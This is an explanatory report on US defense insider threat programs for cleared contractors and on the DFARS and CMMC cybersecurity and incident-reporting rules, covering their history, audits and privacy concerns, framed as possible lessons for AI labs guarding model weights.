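# Insider threat programs and contractor cybersecurity rules in US defense: how effort was divided and what AI labs could learn from it

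## Two kinds of protected information and two ways to steal it

The United States government buys its weapons from private companies, so much of the information a foreign rival would want about those weapons is in company buildings and on company computers. Since 2011 the government has developed two sets of rules for protecting this information. One requires companies with access to classified information to watch for insiders who might steal or leak it. The other requires a much larger group of companies to secure sensitive but unclassified data on their networks and report break-ins. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have a similar problem, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the model. They may be able to learn from how the defense rules turned out.

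Which set of rules applies to a company depends first on the class of information it holds, and only second on how a thief might get at that information. Calling the first set "insider rules" and the second "cyber rules" is therefore convenient but only roughly right. A company with classified files has to keep out hackers as well as watch its own staff. A company with nothing more sensitive than unclassified drawings also has to keep out hackers, but neither set requires it to run an insider threat program, meaning standing arrangements for gathering, combining and reporting signs that someone inside may cause harm.

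### What there is to protect

Suppose the Air Force orders a new air-launched missile from a large contractor, which buys the tail fins from a small machine shop.

The distance at which the missile's radar can detect an enemy aircraft would be classified. The government marks classified information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. The machine shop would not be given the radar's range because it will never need to know it.

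The shop does need a drawing of the fin, with its dimensions, alloy and tolerances. That drawing would normally be controlled unclassified information, or CUI. *About CMMC*, from the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025), defines CUI as information that the government, or a company acting for it, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Losing CUI can still do harm, because a thief with the full set of unclassified drawings would be some way toward copying the airframe, even without any classified documents.

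The shop's delivery schedule for its fins is more routine. If nobody intends to publish it, it is federal contract information (FCI), which is non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. The definition excludes information the government has already made public and simple transactional details that serve only to process a payment, such as the bank details on the shop's invoice.

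These distinctions are less clear in practice than on paper. A company that handles only FCI must meet 15 basic security requirements, while one that handles CUI must meet 110. Yet contractors complain that officials mark CUI inconsistently, and in September the Pentagon was considering how to respond, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Research can also be hard to classify. A university group that openly publishes basic work on the fin's alloy holds neither FCI nor CUI, because public information can't be safeguarded. If the work later becomes something the government controls, the rules apply from then on.

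### Who has to protect it

A company becomes a cleared contractor when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which inspects such companies, finds it eligible for access to classified information and grants it a facility clearance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reported more than 12,500 cleared facilities in *Industrial Security* (2026), relying on a DCSA overview from November 2024. DCSA's *Industrial Security (IS)* (2025) reports about 13,000 for fiscal year 2024.

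Those are buildings, and one company may have several. David Cattler, then DCSA's director, spoke of more than 10,000 cleared companies with 13,000 facilities, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *David Cattler*. Some facilities keep no classified material on site, and their staff hold clearances and do the classified part of their work elsewhere. Not all the companies work for the military. DCSA also acts for 35 other agencies, including NASA and the State Department, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

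The second population is far bigger and much harder to count. The usual figure, roughly 337,000 prime contractors and subcontractors, comes from the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025). This rule amends the department's contracting regulations for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program that checks whether contractors meet the required security standards.

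They began with a number they had on record. In fiscal years 2022 through 2024, an average of 32,756 different companies received defense awards above the micro-purchase threshold, the ceiling for the smallest purchases. Of these, 18,370 had sold only under the simpler procedures for commercial products. Officials assumed that a quarter of that group, 4,592 companies, sold nothing but off-the-shelf goods, which the rule exempts. Taking them out left 28,164. Then they assumed two bidders for every solicitation, which doubled the figure to 56,328, and five subcontractors behind each bidder, which multiplied it by six:

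28,164 × 2 × 6 = 337,968

Everything after the first number is partly guesswork, because the department does not track bidders, subcontractors or companies that sell only off-the-shelf goods. The multiplication also treats every bidder and subcontractor as a separate company. A shop that cuts missile fins may well appear in three rival bids, and it would be counted three times. If officials had assumed two subcontractors per bidder instead of five, the total would have been 168,984. The method also misses some companies, since subcontractors have subcontractors of their own.

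So the 337,968 is an unreliable headcount, but it is good enough for comparing the two groups. Taken at face value, it means about 34 companies fall under the second set of rules for every cleared company. If the true number were half of 337,968, the ratio would still be about 17 to one. Even the 32,756 companies on record as winning awards outnumber the cleared ones by about three to one. The two groups also overlap. The maker of our missile, for example, holds the classified performance data, the fin drawing and the delivery schedule.

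The Department of Defense did not know how many of these companies would handle CUI and how many only FCI, so the number facing the heavier requirements could be considerably smaller. The estimate also describes the program once fully in force, from its fourth year, with small firms making up 68 percent of the total. The department suspended the program's second phase in July 2026. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address long-standing problems. The companies that CMMC finally covers may therefore differ from those in the estimate.

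### How someone might steal it

An insider is a person who causes harm, knowingly or not, by using authorized access. An engineer at the missile company who copies the radar data onto a drive and sells it commits insider theft. A network intrusion is unauthorized entry to a computer system from outside the organization, as when hackers working for a foreign government break into the machine shop's server and take the fin drawing.

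The labels "insider rules" and "cyber rules" fit those two cases, but insiders can also steal CUI, and hackers can also go after classified data. A machinist at the shop could email the fin drawing, which is CUI, to a buyer abroad. If the shop has no clearance, it has no duty to run an insider threat program that might notice, though the security standard for CUI does call for some training on the warning signs. Defenses against the hacking of classified data come from the rules for classified information, under which DCSA must authorize each contractor computer system before it handles that information.

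About 4,550 such systems were in active use in March 2026, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, keeps these minutes for a committee of government and industry representatives. Earlier counts were about 5,500, and DCSA attributed the drop to the removal of duplicate entries. By either count, the rules called "insider rules" for short include a large cybersecurity operation.

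The two channels also overlap. If an engineer opens a malicious attachment and lets hackers in, the engineer is an unwitting insider and the theft is a network intrusion. If a hacker logs in with a stolen password, the computer records a login by an authorized employee. Some losses fit neither channel well. DCSA's list of threats to cleared companies, as GAO relayed it, includes the exploitation of business relationships and academic ties alongside insider threats and cyberattacks. A joint venture partner who asks for information they shouldn't have, for example, is neither a hacker nor, in the usual sense, an insider.

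The class of information is a more workable basis for a rule than the way it is stolen, perhaps partly because officials can mark a document before anybody tries to steal it, while investigators often learn how it was stolen only after the loss, if at all.

The insider rules also cover more than theft. DCSA's *Insider Threat* presents the 2016 amendment, which extended insider threat programs to every cleared contractor, as a response to the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013. In that shooting, a contractor's employee killed twelve people but stole nothing. A program built with such a case in mind looks for troubled people as well as missing files, so it differs in kind from a network security standard.

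### Who is in charge of the rules

Different government offices are responsible for each class of information. Classified information in industry comes under the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace separate agency programs. The Information Security Oversight Office oversees the program's policy. The Secretary of Defense issues its rulebook, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which has been a federal regulation since 2021. DCSA does the daily work of clearing and inspecting companies and reports to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. The insider threat requirements are part of the NISPOM, so security and counterintelligence staff are responsible for them.

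Other officials are responsible for the rules on CUI and FCI. The department's chief information officer runs CMMC, and the acquisition side, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, puts the requirements into contracts. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and the acquisition under secretary, Michael Duffey, announced the freeze on the second phase of CMMC. The freeze did not change the insider threat requirements, and companies must still protect CUI. The department now checks that protection through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments.

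Ownership affects how directly the government can enforce its rules. DCSA deals directly with each cleared facility. If it finds serious failings, it can invalidate the facility's clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts until it fixes the failings. In a bad enough case, it can revoke the clearance. Under CMMC, the department relies mainly on the contract. If a solicitation carries a CMMC requirement, a contracting officer may not make an award to a bidder without the required status. But the department has no contract with the machine shop that makes the fins. It depends on the missile company to pass the requirement down and confirm that the shop meets it. The missile company cannot look up the shop's status in the government's database, so it has to ask the shop.

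The offices' work does overlap in places. Some DCSA staff help cleared companies understand the CUI requirements attached to classified contracts. For certain classified systems, such as shared facilities that small contractors can use instead of building their own, the chief information officer's requirements must be met before DCSA's cybersecurity office will begin its work. Many of the cleared companies at the March meeting recorded in the ISOO minutes would have to follow both sets of rules. They heard about CMMC secondhand, from the defense department's representative, who told them the chief information officer was setting up listening sessions on it.

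The main dates for both sets of rules are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | WikiLeaks disclosures |
| October 7, 2011 | Executive Order 13587 |
| November 21, 2012 | National insider threat policy and minimum standards |
| November 18, 2013 | First DFARS clause on safeguarding unclassified technical information |
| May 18, 2016 | Change 2 to the NISPOM |
| September 29, 2020 | Interim CMMC contract rule |
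| February 24, 2021 | NISPOM in force as a federal regulation |
| October 15, 2024 | Final CMMC program rule |
| September 10, 2025 | Final CMMC contract rule |
| November 10, 2025 | Start of CMMC Phase 1 |
| July 13, 2026 | Suspension of CMMC Phase 2 |

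## Insider threat programs, from the 2011 order to cleared contractors

In 2010 an Army soldier with routine access to classified networks copied hundreds of thousands of documents, which WikiLeaks then published. A team of Department of Defense officials had already made 59 recommendations in April 2000 for protecting the department's computer systems from insiders, according to GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015). After the leak, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up an insider threat program for the department's systems, and President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13587 of October 7, 2011, required one at every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks. The duties of cleared contractors grew out of that order.

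### What the order set up

In the White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011), Obama told agencies to share classified information immediately with authorized users around the world and to keep it secure. These goals were in tension. Wide sharing had contributed to the 2010 leak of diplomatic cables by letting a soldier in Iraq open cables from embassies on every continent.

President Obama's 2011 order divided the work among three groups. A steering committee, led by the Office of Management and Budget and the National Security Staff, would set priorities and report to the president at least once a year on how well agencies were doing. The Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency would jointly develop technical standards for classified networks. An interagency task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, with staff from the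 FBI and the national counterintelligence office, would develop the insider threat program. The task force was to write minimum standards that would bind the executive branch, and then assess whether agencies met them.

Obama's 2011 order required the head of each agency with classified networks to name a senior official, set up an insider threat program, assess the agency's own compliance every year and give outside assessors access. The order provided no money and was subject to what Congress appropriated, so agencies had to fund the staff and software from their existing budgets or ask for more.

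### The minimum standards of 2012

The task force had a year to write the standards and took about six weeks longer. Obama (2012) issued them on November 21 in *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, which lists espionage, violent acts and unauthorized disclosure of classified information among the threats agencies should look for. The government did not publish the details at the time, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats*, but the full text is now in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. Agencies had 180 days, until May 2013, to set up a program. The standards contain 26 tasks under six headings, so some auditors count six minimum standards and others count 26.

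The agency head appoints the senior official responsible for the program. That official writes the agency's policy, reports each year on progress, resources and obstacles, and consults lawyers and privacy staff about what the program does. The official must also ensure that only people who need the collected records can see them.

Most of the work is central analysis, because signs of trouble tend to be scattered among different offices. Personnel staff may know that an analyst has lost a promotion, security staff that the analyst took an unreported trip abroad, and the network team that the analyst has started printing a lot late at night. None of these facts alone gives an office much reason to raise an alarm. The standards therefore call for one team to gather this information, decide whether it justifies an inquiry, keep a record of each matter and resolve it promptly. The team refers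 serious cases to counterintelligence, an inspector general or the FBI. Its members need training in when they must make these referrals, in privacy law and in the consequences of misusing the records.

To do this, the team needs other offices' files, and it is allowed to see many of them. Security offices supply personnel security files, polygraph reports, badge records, reports of foreign travel and contacts, and financial disclosures. Network staff supply usernames, access levels, print logs and records of unauthorized removable drives. Personnel offices supply payroll and disciplinary files and requests to take outside work. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), a handbook for agencies, also lists as useful complaints about lateness, garnished wages, substance abuse and mental health records, and equal opportunity complaints. The task force suggests that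 programs consider border crossings, arrests, bankruptcies and credit reports once they have their own agency's records. Offices agree in advance on thresholds for sending certain information without being asked. The senior official may have to make a special request for the most sensitive files, such as an inspector general's.

User activity monitoring is the most intrusive element. It is the ability to record what a person does, at any time, on any device that accesses government information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal* marks the directive that defines it as not approved for public release, but the task force's guide repeats the definition and describes what an agency's software must be able to do. On every computer that holds or reaches national security information, the software must log keystrokes, capture the screen and the full content of email,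 chat and other applications, keep shadow copies of files, and raise an alert when a user does something program staff have chosen as a trigger.

A trigger might be copying more than a hundred files to a removable drive within an hour. An analyst can then review the screens and keystrokes around the event and judge whether the person was backing up a project or collecting it for somebody else. The task force does not accept ordinary audit logs as a substitute for monitoring, although the two overlap. A log would show that a user opened a file at 9:14 in the evening and printed it, while monitoring would also show what the user typed into a chat window a minute later. Agencies can't monitor people secretly, because every cleared employee signs an agreement accepting that the agency may monitor activity on its networks, classified or not, and may use the results in criminal, security or administrative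 proceedings.

Cleared employees take an awareness course within 30 days of starting work or gaining access to classified information, and again every year. They learn how adversaries recruit insiders, what the warning signs are and how to report them. Agencies must also run an internal website where employees can look up the signs and send a report securely.

### How the duty reached companies

The 2012 standards applied only to agencies. An agency's program covered a contractor's engineer who worked on its classified network, but the engineer's employer did not have to run its own program. On May 18, 2016, the Department of Defense published Change 2 to the NISPOM, requiring every cleared contractor to have an insider threat program.

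Three days later, the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, issued *Industrial Security Letter 2016-02* (2016), which explained how companies should comply. By November 30, 2016, each company had to have a written plan for gathering signs of possible insider threats from its personnel, security, computer and legal staff, and had to certify to the agency that the plan was in place. It also had to appoint a senior official, a cleared employee and US citizen with enough authority to run the program. Staff who already had access to classified information needed awareness training within a year. The revised letter gives that deadline as May 17, 2017, while the law firm Steptoe (2017) told clients it was May 31.

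A company must tell the government if it learns something relevant and credible about a cleared employee under any of the 13 guidelines that the government uses to decide who may hold a clearance. The guidelines cover areas including debt, foreign ties, drug use, criminal conduct, psychological conditions and misuse of computers. A company may therefore have to report an arrest for drunk driving even if nobody suspects the employee of stealing anything.

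Companies got less detailed instructions on monitoring than agencies did. The Defense Security Service told them to detect signs of insider activity by applying the security controls it supplied for classified systems, but it did not list keystroke logging, screen capture or the other capabilities. It also did not extend monitoring to companies' unclassified networks, where many cleared employees do much of their work.

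The agency also committed to considering a company's size and complexity. At a ten-person firm, the facility security officer, who already handles clearances, can also serve as the senior official, and gathering information from every department may take only a conversation. A large corporate group can put one official in charge of the whole program, as long as each cleared company in the group appoints that person separately.

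Sources differ on what prompted Change 2. DCSA cites the Navy Yard shooting, but Steptoe's lawyers traced the rule to Obama's order, and their examples of insiders were Chelsea Manning, the soldier behind the 2010 leak, and Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor who leaked documents in 2013. The two accounts are compatible. DCSA wrote in its 2026 guidance that the requirement stems from the order and the 2012 memorandum, and Obama had already listed violent acts in that memorandum ten months before the shooting. The order was therefore the model for the rule, and the events of 2013 probably added some urgency, since both Snowden and the Navy Yard gunman worked for contractors. Still, the rule's content fits the order better than it fits the shooting. Its stated aim was to detect insiders who pose a risk to classified information, and it covers violence only indirectly, through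 the guidelines on a person's conduct and mental state.

### One case, from first sign to government report

Suppose a court orders the missile company to send a creditor part of the wages of an engineer who works on the classified radar. Before Change 2, the payroll office might simply have processed the order. Now the company needs a way for such information to reach its senior official, so payroll passes it on. Debt falls under the financial guideline, so if the information is relevant and credible, the company must report it to DCSA without waiting to learn whether the engineer has done anything wrong. The report doesn't accuse the engineer of disloyalty, since many loyal people have debts. It lets the government decide whether the debts affect the engineer's eligibility for a clearance.

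In May, a log on the classified system shows that the engineer wrote files to an external drive on three evenings. Some of the files belong to a project the engineer left a year ago. The system administrator tells the senior official, who now has the information from both payroll and the log, while payroll and the administrator each had only their own.

The company may investigate further. The senior official can compare badge records with login times, ask the supervisor whether the engineer needed the old files, and search the company's own systems. The company can suspend the engineer's access in the meantime. It can also ask the engineer directly, though that would alert an engineer who is stealing files. It has no police powers, so it can't search the engineer's home or obtain bank records without consent.

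The engineer may have an innocent explanation, such as grabbing the nearest drive when a reviewer wanted the old test results. That may still break the rules for classified material, and the company has to keep track of the lapse because it must have a way to spot patterns of carelessness, even when no single lapse requires a report. If nobody can explain the downloads, the company must tell DCSA what it knows, and if the facts suggest possible espionage, the NISPOM also requires a written report to the FBI. The government then takes over the investigation, and its adjudicators decide whether the engineer keeps the clearance. The company still makes the decision about employment.

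The case could also start with the government, which has been moving toward automatic checks of clearance holders' financial and criminal records. Sutphin (2018), in *NISPPAC Security Policy Updates*, described pilots of this "continuous evaluation" on behalf of industry members of the government's advisory committee. The pilots had covered 1.1 million cases by the end of 2017, including 308,000 from industry. Eight percent of cases set off an alert, and 74 percent of the hits were financial. The most serious alerts led to an immediate call to the company's security officer, but Sutphin complained that companies could not learn why the government had flagged their employees. Central analysis is supposed to close gaps like the one in the engineer's case, where the government would know about the debts and the company would know about the downloads.

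### The 2021 regulation and the 2026 letter

When the Department of Defense turned the NISPOM into a federal regulation in February 2021, the insider threat requirement became section 117.7(d) of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The bigger change for individual employees was that the regulation brought in a directive from the Director of National Intelligence requiring people with clearances to report their foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. The directive dated from December 2016, but most clearance holders in industry did not have to comply until the department wrote it into the NISPOM.

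Sutphin had warned that approving foreign trips in advance would be a large new burden. Travel reports are useful to an insider threat program, though, because an engineer with debts and odd downloads looks more worrying after three unexplained trips abroad. The directive also required people to report counterintelligence concerns about any clearance holder, where previously they had to report only concerns about colleagues in their own organization. Sutphin thought this change raised legal problems.

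DCSA's latest guidance, *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01*, came out on May 20, 2026. DCSA notes that the letter does not have the force of law, and most of it restates existing duties: a written plan, a senior official, training before access and every year after, and an annual self-inspection that covers the insider threat program.

The main change is in training for the people who run the programs, who used to need only a single introductory course. They now take a curriculum that covers protecting assets, responding to risks, checking records, and privacy and civil liberties, or an equivalent that the company designs. Senior officials who took the post before July 1, 2025 can rely on the old course if they can prove they completed it. DCSA also made separate appointment letters optional if the company lists the official among its key managers in the government's database. An official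 who runs one program for a whole corporate family has to give DCSA a plan for carrying it out.

DCSA had said that a new letter would replace the one from 2016 and help companies judge how mature their programs were under five headings: management, training, access to information, user activity monitoring, and analysis and response. The 2026 letter contains no such maturity measure. It refers companies to a framework that the task force wrote for agencies, and it omits user activity monitoring. The omission does not change the regulation, but a company that relied on the letter alone could conclude that a plan, a manager, some training and a channel for reports were enough.

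### What inspectors and auditors found

The published evidence mostly shows whether programs exist, and much less of it shows whether they catch anyone. The Defense Security Service began checking company programs in December 2016. Its inspectors spent 2017 on what Sutphin called basic compliance, meaning that a company had a program, had named its senior official and was giving the training. Sutphin reported an 8 percent increase in incident reports, which is encouraging but hard to interpret because he gave no starting number. Companies may have noticed more incidents, reported trivial ones to be safe, or had more of them.

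Inspectors also reviewed few companies in depth in those years. For 2018, the agency planned a security review of some depth at 2,135 facilities and a lighter "meaningful engagement" at 11,000, so only about one facility in six could expect the deeper review.

Coverage has improved, but GAO found that the 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025 were less than 40 percent of the inspections DCSA is required to do. DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. In September 2025, they had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record. The two largest categories were faulty procedures (231), including those of insider threat programs, and training and briefings (204), including insider threat briefings. Both categories also cover other problems, so these figures don't show how many companies have weak insider threat programs. DCSA also recorded 815 security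 violations that year, but most involved classified information turning up on an unclassified system, which suggests carelessness more than theft.

The evidence on government agencies is better. The National Insider Threat Task Force has assessed the progress of more than 97 departments and agencies, and outside auditors have examined several in detail. In 2014 and 2015, GAO looked at the Department of Defense and six of its components: three combat support agencies, a military service, a combatant command and a service sub-command. GAO chose the six partly for their history of insider incidents, so they aren't representative of the whole department. Two analysts scored each program independently and resolved their differences. In January 2015, about 20 months after the deadline, two of the six components met all the standards. The table below covers seven organizations because it also counts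 the department itself.

| Standard | Number of tasks | Organizations that had completed every task (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official | 7 | 3 |
| Central analysis and response | 3 | 3 |
| Program staff | 5 | 4 |
| Access to information | 4 | 5 |
| User activity monitoring | 4 | 2 |
| Training and awareness | 3 | 4 |

Monitoring lagged furthest behind. All six components told GAO that they could monitor activity on classified networks, but only two did enhanced monitoring widely. One was piloting it with a small group, and two relied on a network security application that the task force did not regard as full user activity monitoring. Only three had a baseline of normal activity, without which unusual downloads are hard to identify. Five had no formal way of passing on lessons from past incidents. That September, the DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of the Military Services' Insider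 Threat Programs* (2015) found that the military services did not fully meet the standards either.

Some gaps remained years after those early audits at the Department of Energy, which is in charge of the safety of the country's nuclear weapons. The department set up its program in 2014. Nine years later, GAO's *Nuclear Security* reported that the department still had not fully implemented the standards, and The Hill's *Watchdog* gives the shortfall as seven of the 26. By then, independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, according to Defense One (2023).

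Exchange Monitor's *Energy Department efforts to root out insider threats still piecemeal* gives two of GAO's explanations. The department had divided the work between its security office, where the senior official worked, and its counterintelligence office, which handled analysis and response and reported separately to the Secretary of Energy. It had also never calculated how many people or how much money the program needed. MeriTalk reported that GAO later kept two recommendations about the program on its priority list for the department.

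The results from agencies do not apply directly to companies, which have a less detailed standard to meet and, if they are small, far fewer offices to connect. But the Energy case suggests that appointing a senior official achieves little if someone else controls the analysis. A company could have the same problem if it appoints its security officer to the post but leaves the computer logs with a separate department.

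### The Teixeira leak

Even a well-organized program depends on people being willing to report a colleague. Jack Teixeira, an airman first class at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod, posted classified documents on Discord, a chat platform, in a leak that became public in April 2023. Separately from the criminal case, the Air Force inspector general investigated his unit, the 102nd Intelligence Wing. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*, the inspector general found that people in the unit had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some of them deliberately did not report everything they knew.

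The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty, according to MPR News' *Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and the Air Force moved the intelligence group's mission to other organizations. Teixeira later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

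Teixeira was a serviceman on a government network, so the contractor rules didn't apply to him. But contractors' programs also depend on someone who works near the insider noticing something and telling the program office before the office can connect it with anything else. In the summer of 2023, after a department-wide security review, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told components to confirm that people with access to the most sensitive intelligence still needed it. He also called for a joint office to oversee user activity monitoring across the department's networks. These measures could have made Teixeira's searches harder to carry out or easier to spot, but they do little about coworkers who are reluctant to get someone into trouble.

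### Whistleblowers and private lives

Encouraging employees to report each other and recording what they type has drawbacks. Software used to catch spies can also expose an employee who is writing to an inspector general about waste or to a member of Congress about an unlawful program. If employees believe that somebody reads every keystroke, some will not complain through legal channels, and a few may go to the press instead. Employees who know that the insider threat team may see their mental health records or equal opportunity complaints have a reason to avoid treatment or put up with discrimination.

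Section 7(e) of Obama's order bars anyone carrying it out from seeking to deter, detect or mitigate disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, whether by government employees or contractors. Under the 2012 policy and standards, agencies must consult lawyers and privacy officials, train program staff in privacy law, and tell monitored employees what protects them from unnecessary monitoring and from retaliation for whistleblowing. The National Insider Threat Task Force also advises agencies to include whistleblower protection officials in the planning and to have lawyers review the triggers. For companies, DCSA's 2026 curriculum makes a modest addition, a new course on privacy and civil liberties.

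These safeguards may not protect employees much. Section 7(e) covers only lawful disclosures, so it doesn't protect someone who gives a journalist classified evidence of wrongdoing. It limits what a program may target, but monitoring software can capture a message to an inspector general along with everything else, and an analyst may have to read the message to find out what it is. By its own terms, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Under one of the task force's best practices, if an inspector general or the head of a program that helps employees with personal problems refuses to hand over information, a higher official makes the final decision. An employee who had spoken to either of them in confidence might reasonably have expected the refusal to stand.

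## The contract clause on protecting data and reporting cyber incidents

The main rule for CUI is a contract clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, DFARS 252.204-7012. A company that accepts the clause agrees to secure its networks to a federal standard and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. Before the Department of Defense required these reports, it relied on companies to submit them voluntarily.

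### From volunteers to a contract clause

In 2008 the department began exchanging information about hackers with defense companies that volunteered. Terry Kalka, the program's director at the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), described the exchange in a speech covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD Cyber Crime Center official warns industry about AI-boosted cyberattack ‘kill chain’* (2026). He said that the government and companies share information with each other and, most importantly in his view, that companies share it with one another through DC3. The sharing is anonymous unless a member waives that protection, according to Kalka's slides in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*. Without anonymity, a company that warned others about a break-in would also be telling its customers and rivals that its defenses had failed.

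The program admitted its 1,000th member in November 2022, HSToday reported, and had about 1,300 by spring 2026. Members get free services, including analysis of their firewall logs. Host (2026) reports in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* that the only cost of joining is a few hundred dollars for a digital certificate. The 1,300 members equal less than 0.5% of the 337,968 companies in the department's CMMC estimate, although companies without CUI can't join.

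The first version of the clause, in November 2013, covered controlled technical information, meaning technical data with a military or space use, such as the fin drawing. According to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), companies had to report only incidents that affected this information. If hackers got into the machine shop's server but never reached the drawing, the shop didn't have to report the break-in.

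The Department of Defense rewrote the clause in August 2015 to implement two laws requiring contractors to report network penetrations. The new version applied to the whole of any contractor system that held protected data, and it extended protection beyond technical information to other sensitive categories. It also covered incidents that could stop a company from providing "operationally critical support," such as airlift or sealift for deployed forces. NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) on non-government systems, replaced the 2013 table of security controls. In December 2015 the department extended the deadline for meeting the standard to December 31, 2017.

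The final version took effect on October 21, 2016, and eased some of the demands on companies. The Department of Defense exempted contracts solely for off-the-shelf goods, confirmed that fundamental research involves no protected data, and narrowed the cases in which a prime contractor must pass the clause to a subcontractor. But it also set a security standard for outside cloud providers. Each contract carried the version that was current when it was signed, so companies with several contracts could be bound by different versions. Companies asked the department to update all the contracts at once. It declined, though contracting officers could amend individual contracts on request.

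The clause has changed little since then. It refers to whichever version of NIST SP 800-171 is in effect when the department invites bids, so a new revision would automatically change what bidders must do. The department has prevented that with an exception that holds contractors to Revision 2, described in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation*. The department left the clause as it was when it reorganized its cybersecurity clauses in 2026, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

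### What the clause covers

The current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects "covered defense information", which is in effect CUI connected with a defense contract. If the department supplies the information, it has to mark it or identify it in the contract. The clause also covers information that the company collects, develops, receives, uses or stores in doing the work. If the machine shop's engineers produce a new drawing of the fin, nobody in the government has seen or marked it, so the shop has to work out for itself whether the clause applies.

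The security requirements apply to any unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits this information, whether the contractor runs it or someone else does so on the contractor's behalf. At a minimum, the system must meet NIST SP 800-171, whose 110 requirements include rules on passwords, access rights, removable drives and responding to incidents. The contractor must take further measures if it reasonably decides that its situation calls for them. It can ask the department's chief information officer to agree that a requirement doesn't apply, or that another measure works equally well. In 2016 the department said these decisions typically took five business days.

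A company may store the data with an outside cloud provider, but it must ensure the provider's security is equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on reporting incidents, handing over malware, preserving evidence and giving the government access. A different clause covers security for cloud services that a contractor operates on the government's behalf.

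A prime contractor must include the clause, unaltered except for the names of the parties, in every subcontract that will involve covered defense information or operationally critical support. The subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. The department leaves enforcement to the prime contractor. If a supplier refuses the terms, covered defense information may not go onto its systems.

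The clause defines cyber incidents broadly, to include any action taken through computer networks that compromises information or has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the data in it. A company may therefore have to report a break-in before it knows whether it has lost anything. The definition applies regardless of who was responsible. A machinist who emails the fin drawing to a buyer abroad has used a network to give information to an unauthorized person, so the shop would have to report that too if it discovered the email.

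### A break-in at the machine shop

Suppose the shop's computer administrator discovers at 9:00 on a Monday morning that an unfamiliar account has been copying files from the server that holds the fin drawing.

| When | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Machine shop | Discovers the intruder, which starts the 72 hours |
| Monday to Thursday | Machine shop | Looks for the computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, and makes images (complete copies) of the affected systems |
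| By Thursday, 9:00 | Machine shop | Reports to the department through its website |
| As soon as practicable | Machine shop | Gives the missile company the number of the report |
| Once it has isolated any malware | Machine shop | Sends the malware to DC3 |
| After the report arrives | DC3 | Forwards it to the contracting officer named in it, who alerts the offices whose contracts are involved |
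| For at least 90 days after reporting | Machine shop | Keeps the images and relevant records of network traffic |
| During those 90 days | Department of Defense | Asks for the images or declines them |

The shop needs to make the images before it wipes the server and gets back to cutting fins, because wiping the server would destroy the evidence the clause requires it to keep. The 90 days start when the shop reports the incident, not when it discovers it, so if the shop reports on Thursday, it must keep the images until a Wednesday almost 13 weeks later.

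The reporting website requires the same kind of digital certificate that members of the voluntary program need. A small company that has never had an incident may not have one when it first needs to report. DC3's *Mandatory and Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* tells companies without a certificate to email the center for help.

A contractor has 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and by then its administrator may know which account the intruder used but not which files they took. One commenter on the 2015 versions of the clause objected that 72 hours was too short to investigate and confirm an incident. The Defense Department replied in 2016 that companies should report whatever they had and send the rest later. That is a reasonable answer for the first report, but the contractor still has to investigate and may need to hire an outside expert.

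The shop must send any malware to DC3, which has a website for receiving it, and never to the contracting officer. If the department decides to assess the damage, it can ask for the images and for access to other information or equipment it needs for forensic analysis. The shop should mark its trade secrets and personal data, which the government must protect against unauthorized release.

The clause entitles the missile company only to the number of the report. Anything further depends on its own agreement with the shop, so it could know that one of its suppliers has had an incident without knowing whether the fin drawing was stolen.

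### What the government does with a report

All these reports go to DC3, which the Air Force oversees. Kalka's unit analyzes each one alongside intelligence from other sources and warns other companies about the intruders' methods. It also posts reports on a classified network and sends copies to DCSA. If an incident involves a significant loss of CUI or a new method of attack, DC3 must notify designated senior officials within three business days. According to GAO, DC3 briefs Cyber Command and other agencies on new mandatory reports twice a week.

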